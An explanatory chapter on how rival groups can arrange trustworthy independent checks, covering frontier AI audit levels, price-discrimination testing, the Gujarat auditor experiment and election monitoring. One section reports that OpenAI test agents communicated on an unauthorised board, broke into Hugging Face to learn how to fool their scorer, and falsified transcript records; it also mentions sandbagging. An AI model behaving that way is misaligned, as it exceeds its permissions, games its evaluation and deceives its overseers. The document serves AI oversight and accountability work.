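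Testers can compare prices using only ordinary customer accounts, but they cannot learn this way why the service charges unions more or whether its operator knew. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what deeper checks would require.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" systems are general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the most capable. The proposal leaves out companies that only build services on other companies' models, which may include the purchasing service's operator. But they argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

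They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. These are unrelated to C2PA's Assurance Levels, which concern how securely a camera or program signs media.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
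| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
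| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs across the company's computers and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced AI.

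Auditors at AAL-1 take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 they gather their own evidence but still assume that the company is not deceiving them. Only the two highest levels address deliberate deception, and neither was feasible in January 2026. A coalition that thinks a company is lying therefore cannot yet buy an audit that would rule out deception, however much it spends.

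Auditors at AAL-2, a cheaper level of audit, repeat some of the developer's own tests, so they could discover that it had published only the favourable results. They also look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide its abilities.

Most assessments in December 2025 fell well short of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them. Public reports left out details of the method and sometimes the evaluator's name. Evaluations concentrated on models and rarely examined how a company makes decisions. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the problems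 first-hand, but their employers would also benefit from more demand for audits.

### Checking that the tested version is the one people use

An operator could give testers a model that treats everyone fairly and give customers the same model with different instructions. Most commercial systems add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to whatever the user types. If the purchasing service's system prompt included an instruction to charge unions more, tests of the model alone would not reveal it.

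The mismatch can be unintentional. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to instructions, filters or tools that make an audit's conclusions outdated even though the model hasn't changed. Auditors can also test a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one.

At AAL-2, auditors compare "statistical signatures" of the tested and deployed models. A simple way to do this is to send both models the same questions many times and compare how often each answer comes back. If the tested model recommends the cheapest supplier 90% of the time and the deployed model only 60%, the two differ in some way, even if the operator gives them the same version number. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the models are the same, because they may differ on questions the testers didn't ask.

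For the pricing question, the groups can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the public service through ordinary accounts that the operator doesn't know about. They should record the dates and repeat a small part of the test every month. When they publish the finding, they should also state what would make it out of date, such as a new model or a change in the pricing rules.

### Running the test and repeating it

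The testers now run the 200 pairs, using fresh accounts to keep the results as close to independent as possible. Representatives of both groups can watch, but the operator should not. When a test must run on a developer's own computers, Brundage and colleagues want a secure environment where the developer can't observe or influence it.

A second team, chosen by the other side, then repeats the test with its own accounts and the same written scoring rule. The two results will differ by chance. If the first team finds overcharging in 15% of 200 pairs, its margin of error is about 5 points at 95% confidence. The margin for the difference between two such teams is about 7 points:

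1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.07

A second result of 20% would therefore be consistent with the first, while 30% would suggest that the teams had worked differently or that the service had changed. The groups should also agree in advance on how much difference to allow, or the side that dislikes the finding will treat any difference as a refutation.

If instead none of the 200 pairs shows overcharging, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, because a service that overcharged that often would pass all 200 only about one time in twenty (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system treats real customers than this calculation implies.

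### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Evaluators can also investigate something a system has already done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and methods.

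The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

All the main records came from OpenAI. It gave the investigators a copy of a message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, that the agents had set up without permission. It also first gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also spoke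 to nine OpenAI researchers and spent six days on the premises instead of the planned two.

They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they tested whether the records were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them among the transcripts. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

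METR reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than steal the answers.

Some of the agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, the record showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out more skilful ones, and they had to leave most of the reading to AI tools they considered unreliable.

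Several other matters remained open:

- By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over computers that hosted the board, according to OpenAI. OpenAI copied the board the next day, so agents could have altered or deleted messages first. METR thinks this unlikely.
- OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign to the contrary but had no independent copies.
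- They could not question the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

The agreed questions also left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but it shows how much investigators can leave out even when they answer every agreed question.

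OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR. It agrees that an internal research model was mainly responsible and that the agents used unauthorised channels to communicate. It also covers the break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, most of which was outside METR's scope. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

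The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. METR worked from OpenAI's records, and OpenAI drew on METR's findings when it wrote its report. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The date the attack ended is better supported, because Hugging Face reports that it cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches METR's reading of the transcripts.

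The day before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this included running every model involved to see whether it would repeat the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar incidents. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and the agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

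### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. An auditor may see trade secrets, customers' data or details that would help someone misuse a model, and export controls may forbid showing some of this to foreign nationals. Companies that use the same auditor worry that it will pass ideas between them. Evaluators can also be attacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

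Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. Before a merger, a small "clean team" may study the other company's secrets while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers and divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried running evaluations inside a protected area of a chip, which keeps each side's secrets from the other. They have tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

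These methods protect secrets but don't determine which information should count as secret. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, information that a company regards as intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. This leads to disputes over redactions.

METR's agreements with OpenAI show how much control a developer can have over what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and that the review changed no conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public therefore should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

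In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. METR also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

Evaluators can at least tell readers what a public report leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, opens with a statement on whether the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also tried to mark wherever its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. A coalition should require both disclosures in its contract with an evaluator. The developer can have a fixed period to correct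 factual errors and request redactions, but it should have no right to delay or block an unfavourable finding.

### Embedded evaluators and audit laws in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same.

Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge for one evaluator by mid-October. Six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings and could require only narrow redactions, which METR could challenge in public. This was Anthropic's description, and METR did not immediately comment. Other evaluators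 have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had already reviewed Anthropic reports before the new arrangement, so the new reviews do not show what the extra access achieved.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which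 a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The published terms support him, since they give each organisation the access its assessment needs rather than the access an employee has. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, Apollo may also publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

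ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which OpenAI and five other companies signed in September, includes independent assessment of their safety controls. It is voluntary, so a coalition cannot use it to force a developer to admit an auditor.

Legislation may offer more, but existing rules differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly covered unintended behaviour by AI systems, which would include a system deceiving people without being instructed to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covered it fully. A rule that fully covers a risk may still not give outsiders a right to inspect anything. Before relying on any such measure, including Illinois's SB 315, California's auditor law or the EU's powers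 under its AI Act, a coalition should find out who appoints the auditor, which records the developer must open, who receives the unredacted report and what happens if the developer refuses.

Where no law compels access, the groups can still agree on how to respond if a company refuses it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. For example, if the purchasing service's operator won't show anyone its system prompt, the union and the employers might agree to treat its claim of equal pricing as unproven and decline to renew their contracts until it discloses the prompt.

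## Keeping the checkers independent and trusted by rival groups

Suppose the purchasing service's operator agrees to an evaluation and offers to choose and pay the evaluator. Most audits work this way, including those of company accounts. But an evaluator who reports overcharging may lose the next contract, so the union has reason to doubt an evaluator who reports no overcharging.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

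*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but honest measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

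The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half in a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors by lot, and a plant could not dismiss its auditor.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeats "backchecks".
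- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at plants in the old system and found its audits unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just below it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

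Under the new system, the overstatement fell to about 5 points, a drop of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms. But false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly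 for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They argue that the four parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business.

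### Paying AI evaluators from a common fund

The union, the employers and the operator could copy much of this. Before the test, each would pay into a fund, because an evaluator paid by the union alone would have a reason to find overcharging, just as one paid by the operator would have a reason to miss it. They would draw the evaluator by lot from a list all three accept, and the fee would be the same whatever the evaluator found. A second team would repeat, say, 40 of the 200 paired purchases without telling the first team which ones.

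The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure, whereas most AI developers admit evaluators voluntarily and could refuse one chosen by lottery. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can examine an advanced AI system in depth, and a lottery among three evaluators who used to work together would offer little independence.

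Accuracy is also harder to reward in AI testing. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same instruments at the same outlet, but a skilled AI evaluator may find a hidden behaviour that the second team misses, and she would then lose a bonus that depended on matching results. The fund should instead reward findings that a second team can reproduce from the written method. AI testers have one advantage, because a developer can preserve an exact version of a model for the second team, while a factory's discharge changes from day to day.

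Better reports may also change little unless someone acts on them. The Gujarat regulator could disconnect a plant, but a coalition may only be able to cancel its contracts.

### Who funds AI evaluation now

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers and plans to run pilot audits. *The Launch of AVERI*, by its co-founder Brundage, lists its funders, which include foundations, a venture firm, the AI Underwriting Company, and several former employees and current non-executive staff of leading AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered free credits to use their models. Brundage used to work at OpenAI.

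This disclosure is useful, but it gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether the largest donor provides 10% of the budget or 45%. The credits are also hard to judge, because free access to the models an evaluator needs saves money it would otherwise have to raise, but the companies can stop offering it.

Public money removes some of these conflicts. The UK's AI Security Institute does not need developers' money to pay its staff, but it still depends on them for voluntary access to models. A coalition member that distrusts the British government may also distrust its institute. METR has admitted that it considered how a harsh report might affect future invitations, which shows that access can influence an evaluator even when money does not. A coalition should therefore ask evaluators to declare how much each funder gives, any free use of models, staff members' shareholdings and previous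 jobs, and any access that a developer can withdraw.

Brundage also proposes an AI equivalent of the US board that has inspected financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new board could check evaluators' work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It would play the same role for the whole profession as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, but its own independence would also need protecting.

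### When the money stops

An honest checker can also shut down if its main donor stops funding it. In early 2025, the United States ended most of its support for democracy work abroad. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) reports that all US electoral assistance ended, along with 97% of the democracy, governance and human rights awards from the aid agency USAID. Devex's *How democracy became an early casualty of USAID's demise* reports that every programme in the US global election monitoring system was cancelled.

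Nearly half of the organisations that the Global Democracy Coalition surveyed had relied on the US for at least half of their budgets. In IFES's *Assessing the Impact of Foreign Aid Rollbacks on Civil Society*, 84% of respondents said they had lost funding in 2025 because of cuts by the US or other governments. Both organisations work in this field and want donors to return. Their surveys also covered many kinds of democracy groups, so election monitors may have fared better or worse than the respondents as a whole.

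The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) warns that opponents may portray a foreign-funded parallel vote tabulation (PVT) as interference. It advises donors to keep their names off the work and to stress that they did not design the method. But a coalition should not hide who its donors are, because being caught hiding a donor would look worse than having a foreign one.

Capping each donor's share of the budget, such as at 20%, would let a checking body survive the loss of any one donor. But raising money from many small donors takes time, and several donors may leave together, as governments did in 2025. The body should also keep enough in reserve to finish any investigation it starts.

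### The arrests in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe held national elections on 23 August 2023. Two civic groups, the Zimbabwe Election Support Network (ZESN) and the Election Resource Centre (ERC), planned to estimate the result from a sample of polling stations. That night, police carried out four raids in the capital, Harare, and arrested 39 people, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Zimbabwe 2023 Final Report*. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2024* states that police also took laptops, phones and other equipment.

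The authorities charged the 39 under a law against publishing purported results before the official announcement. A police spokesman claimed their work was part of an opposition plan to announce results first, according to the Zimbabwe Human Rights NGO Forum's *Human Rights Alert 24 to 25 August 2023* (2023). Yet the electoral commission had encouraged independent parallel counts before by-elections the previous year, as the Forum pointed out in Pindula's *Zimbabwe Human Rights NGO Forum Condemns Arrest Of ZESN, ERC Election Observers* (2023).

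A court released the monitors on bail on 25 August. The next day, the commission declared that President Emmerson Mnangagwa had won with 52.6% of the vote. Unlike in previous elections, it did not publish results for each polling station. The monitors published no projection either, so the EU mission concluded that nobody could independently verify the result.

Prosecutors dropped the charges the following May for lack of evidence, according to Pindula's *Charges Dropped For ZESN And ERC Staff Arrested In August 2023* (2024). allAfrica (2024) puts the number of defendants at 35. By then it was too late to restore the count.

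ZESN, the ERC and two church-based groups had sent out more than 10,000 observers, but raids on a few offices stopped the projection. A coalition can reduce this risk by having observers send every report to two centres at once, run by different members in different countries. Staff at the second centre would need to be able to finish the work alone. This protects the data but not the observers. WFD tells funders to ask beforehand whether observers could face detention and how the organisers would look after them.

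### Monitors who praise flawed elections

Governments can also bring in friendlier monitors. *Blaming the Refs* distinguishes this tactic from attacks on a critical monitor's credibility. When these compliant "zombie" monitors give their endorsement, the public is left unsure whom to believe.

Some international election monitoring groups are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They may send only a few people for a single day, visit hardly any polling stations and praise the vote before it has finished. They often have official-sounding names and bring respected former politicians. Such groups observed about 23% of national elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with serious monitors stayed fairly stable.

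A voter who had time to read only the headlines about Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020 would have learned that international observers disagreed. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition, while the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, called the election competitive, open and free.

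In Zimbabwe, the imitation was cruder. People linked to a pro-government group set up "exit poll survey" stands near 19% of the polling stations that EU observers visited, to track voters before and after they voted. The EU mission thought this might have intimidated voters.

A company under investigation could similarly hire a laboratory with a neutral name to issue a favourable report. The coalition should ask any new checker for its raw data, its method and an earlier report that criticised whoever had invited or paid it. The data matter most, because a laboratory posing as independent might prepare a few mild criticisms to pass this check.

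Reputation alone is a poor guide to a checker's quality. In Tunisia, Arab League observers increased public confidence in an election more than better-qualified observers from the EU and the United States did, perhaps because people felt closer to the Arab League observers. It is also a mistake to dismiss a checker because of its label. Researchers have classed the Southern African Development Community's monitors as low-quality, but after Zimbabwe's 2023 election they faced orchestrated media attacks alongside the EU mission.

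### One neutral checker or several partisan ones

A coalition could appoint a single neutral body, which would cost less than several separate teams and avoid the conflicting reports that worried Fearon. But anyone who captured, bankrupted or raided that body would leave the coalition with no checkers. Neutral staff can also become partisan over time, and WFD warns that this happens even to highly professional groups when a government abuses human rights.

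Alternatively, the union, the employers and other members could each run a checker and examine one another's work. Each has a strong motive to find the others' mistakes, and a result is most convincing when a group accepts it against its own interest. If the employers' team finds that the union paid more, nobody can dismiss the finding as union propaganda. But partisan checkers may argue indefinitely, or privately agree to ignore something that embarrasses them all.

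Mixed teams combine some of the advantages. One union member and one employers' representative could watch each test purchase together and sign the same record. This takes twice as much staff time, and either observer can obstruct the work by refusing to sign. The rules should therefore let the test continue if an observer refuses, with her reasons attached to the record. For most disputes, mixed teams could collect one set of data for each coalition member to analyse separately.

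### A signing key that five groups share

If one official holds the key that signs the coalition's findings, anyone who bribes, robs or arrests her can issue findings in the coalition's name. The five groups can instead divide the key so that signing requires at least three of them.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone picks a formula that equals 7 when x is zero, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives the five holders its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type. If police seize the shares of holders 4 and 5, the other three can still recover the key:

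3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

Two holders cannot do this, because a curve of this type can pass through their two points and still have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents two shares from narrowing down the answer.

In this simple version, whoever creates or combines the shares sees the whole key. With a **threshold signature**, the holders create their shares jointly and each computes part of the signature, so no device ever holds the complete key.

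The table assumes, for illustration, that each share has a 10% chance of theft and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the holders cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of five | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Three of five is a reasonable compromise for ordinary findings. For a statement that would trigger a strike, members might prefer four of five and accept more delay.

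Losing two of the five shares removes most of the safety margin. If fire destroys two shares, all three remaining holders must take part, so any one of them can block a signature. The chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If a thief has taken the two shares, he needs only one more, and the chance that he gets at least one of the other three is also 27%. In either case, the three remaining holders should meet in person that day, create a new key with five new shares and sign a notice retiring the old key.

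These figures also assume that the shares fail independently, so no three holders should share an office, a police force or a computer supplier.

It could also require ordinary signatures from three of the five groups instead of using a shared key. This is simpler, and everyone can see who signed. A shared key can conceal which three took part, which protects them from reprisals but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a false finding.

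### Rotation, open methods and removing a member

Regular rotation keeps checkers from growing too close to the people they check. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. This did not prevent false reports, because the plant still chose and paid the next auditor. Rotation also wastes knowledge that checkers have gained in complicated work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit audits with high start-up costs. A coalition could appoint evaluators for three years, replace a third of them each year and choose the replacements by lot.

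Publishing the method lets rivals repeat a test and spot mistakes, but it can also help an operator prepare for it. The coalition can publish the question, scoring rule and sampling method beforehand but keep the specific accounts and purchases secret until testing ends. If it gives every member a hash of the secret list at the start, nobody can quietly replace an inconvenient test later.

The coalition needs removal rules before anyone is accused, covering acts such as hiding a payment or inventing data. If three of the other four members could expel the accused, a captured group of three could expel both honest members, one after the other. Requiring all four votes would prevent this but would let a single ally protect a corrupt member. The coalition could let three members suspend another immediately and leave permanent removal to an outside arbitrator whom all five chose at the beginning.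 A suspended member could not take part in signing but could still read the evidence and publish an objection. After a removal, the remaining members must retire the shared key, because the removed member's share would still work.

### When two trusted checkers disagree

In 2017, international observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's presidential election, but the country's Supreme Court then annulled it. The court found that the election had not been sufficiently transparent or verifiable, according to The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (2018). Angry Kenyans told John Kerry, who had led the Carter Center's observers, not to come back for the next election. Voters had to decide how to weigh conflicting judgments from two recognized authorities.

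When checkers disagree, a coalition should first find out whether they answered the same question. Suppose one team finds that the purchasing service overcharged the union account in 30 of 200 pairs, or 15%, and another finds 4 in 200, or 2%. The 13-point gap probably isn't due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points at 95% confidence. The teams exchange their saved quotes and discover that the first used accounts with a year of past orders, while the second opened new ones. Both results may be right, because the service may charge unions more only after it has data on their buying habits.

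A third team, chosen by lot, can then test old and new accounts side by side. The team should not know which result each side prefers. Averaging the two findings would give 8.5%, which might be wrong for both kinds of account, and a vote among the members would only show which side they support.

If one team reports a behaviour and the other reports seeing nothing, the third team should first try to reproduce the positive finding, because failing to find a behaviour is weaker evidence than finding it. If a checker refuses to show its data, the coalition should treat it as having made no finding. Otherwise, a friendly substitute could create a disagreement whenever it liked.

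Some disagreements will remain, and members should record those findings as unresolved, list the facts both teams accept and say what evidence would settle the rest. They can still take easily reversed steps that either result would justify, such as demanding the operator's records or renewing the contract for one month instead of a year.

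## Publishing findings so that every group sees the same thing

Suppose the third team confirms that the purchasing service charges unions more once it has a year of their orders, and emails its report to all five groups. Every group now knows this, but none knows whether the others received the report, so they may still fail to act together.

Replies help, but they never remove the doubt. The employers can confirm that they have the report, but they don't know whether their confirmation arrived. The union can acknowledge the confirmation, but then it doesn't know whether its acknowledgment arrived. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. If messages can go missing, no number of confirmations produces common knowledge.

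The groups don't need certainty if the only danger is an ordinary fault. In the earlier example, at least four of the five groups had to take part, and no group would act on less than a 0.9 chance of success. If each email independently has a 5% chance of getting lost, a group that has the report can calculate that the chance that at least three of the other four have it is 0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 0.99, which is above the required 0.9.

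A deceiver that controls the email system can choose which messages to block. It needs to stop only two copies, and it can forge the confirmations. The groups therefore need an event that each can see the others witnessing, such as a press conference they all attend or a broadcast at an hour they all know.

### The same text at the same hour

When the test begins, the coalition should announce the date and hour of publication, so that everyone notices if no bulletin appears. The evening before publication, a representative of each group receives the final file, computes its hash and compares it with the other representatives' hashes in person or by phone. At ten the next morning, all five groups put the file on their own websites and present it together. An employer who distrusts the union's website can download the file from the employers' association. If two sites carry different files,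 anyone can prove it by comparing them.

The groups should also print the hash in newspapers and read it out on the radio, so that a deceiver who controls their websites cannot replace the file unnoticed. A printed hash protects a bulletin in the same way that witnesses protect a log. The newspaper needs the hash the evening before, but this won't reveal the finding if the file contains a long random number, which stops anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash.

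A standard hash has 64 characters and takes about half a minute to read aloud. Printing only the first 16 would be unsafe. Although there are 2⁶⁴ possible strings of that length, someone who wrote both versions of a bulletin would need only about 2³² (four billion) attempts to find two versions with the same 16 characters, which an ordinary computer can do within hours. Matching all 64 characters would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which nobody can make.

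Members should read the bulletin itself, because a chatbot's summary of it may differ from one reader to the next.

### What to settle before the result is known

WFD tells funders to ask whether election monitors have considered how they would respond if their projection challenges the official result, confirms it or is too close to call. A coalition can go further and write the opening paragraph of a bulletin for each of the three outcomes before the test, including the action that outcome would trigger. If it waits, the union and the employers may describe the same 15% overcharging rate so differently that readers think there are two findings.

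The coalition should not release partial results. Suppose the groups have agreed to cancel their contracts if at least 20% of 200 paired purchases show overcharging, and the true rate is 15%. The full test has about a 3% chance of reaching the threshold by luck, but the first 40 pairs have a 24% chance. If a member leaks those early results, the coalition may split, with some groups cancelling while others wait for the rest. WFD also advises against "rolling" projections, which change as reports come in, because they can confuse the public.

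It is hard to hold back a result until it is ready when others are already announcing theirs. Brothers and colleagues point out that exit polls usually come out before a PVT because they don't have to wait for the count. But about half of the voters approached refuse to answer even a well-run exit poll, and others may lie. In one Ukrainian parliamentary election, exit polls put the wrong party first and wrongly predicted that another would enter parliament. The coalition will face similar pressure if a newspaper runs its own ten test purchases. It should therefore say in advance when its result will appear and why it takes that long.

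The groups should also publish results that disappoint them. If they run 20 tests of an honest service, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A coalition that published only alarms would probably accuse an honest operator, even if it reported every alarm accurately. When results are too close to call, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy advises election monitors to publish the data that show why. It accepts withholding a projection only if the parallel vote tabulation failed, for instance because too few reports arrived. Even then, the coalition should announce the failure at the promised hour, since silence would leave each group to invent its own explanation.

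WFD allows monitors to present results privately to the main political players to build their trust, provided everyone has equal access. By the same rule, if a coalition lets the operator see a draft to correct factual errors, all five groups should see it at the same time.

The bulletin should include the saved quotes, the scoring rule and the calculation, so that a hostile reader can check the result by repeating the calculation. In elections, for example, a lot can depend on this kind of check.

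### The wrong formula in Georgia

ISFED, the group whose count had contradicted Georgia's official result in 2003, published a PVT estimate the day after the parliamentary election of 31 October 2020. It gave the ruling party, Georgian Dream, 45.8% of the vote, compared with 48.2% in the official count. According to OC Media, all eight opposition parties that won seats called the election rigged, partly because of irregularities that ISFED and other monitors had reported. The parties used the PVT figures as evidence for several weeks, according to Agenda.ge's *ISFED chair resigns following error in parallel vote count data* (2020).

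The PVT estimate was wrong. Civil.ge's *ISFED Revises Parallel Vote Tabulation Results* reports that on 11 December ISFED said it had mistakenly included invalid ballots when calculating the parties' shares. This lowered every party's share by roughly the same proportion, just under 4%, so the largest party lost the most points. Gamtsemlidze's *ISFED adjusts Election vote count, opposition continues to protest* gives figures showing that Georgian Dream had lost 1.8 points, the main opposition bloc one point and the smaller parties 0.1 or 0.2. The error therefore made it look as if officials had inflated the ruling party's vote.

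ISFED's corrected range for Georgian Dream was 46.9% to 48.3%, which includes the official result. The same 0.7-point margin around its first estimate would have excluded that result.

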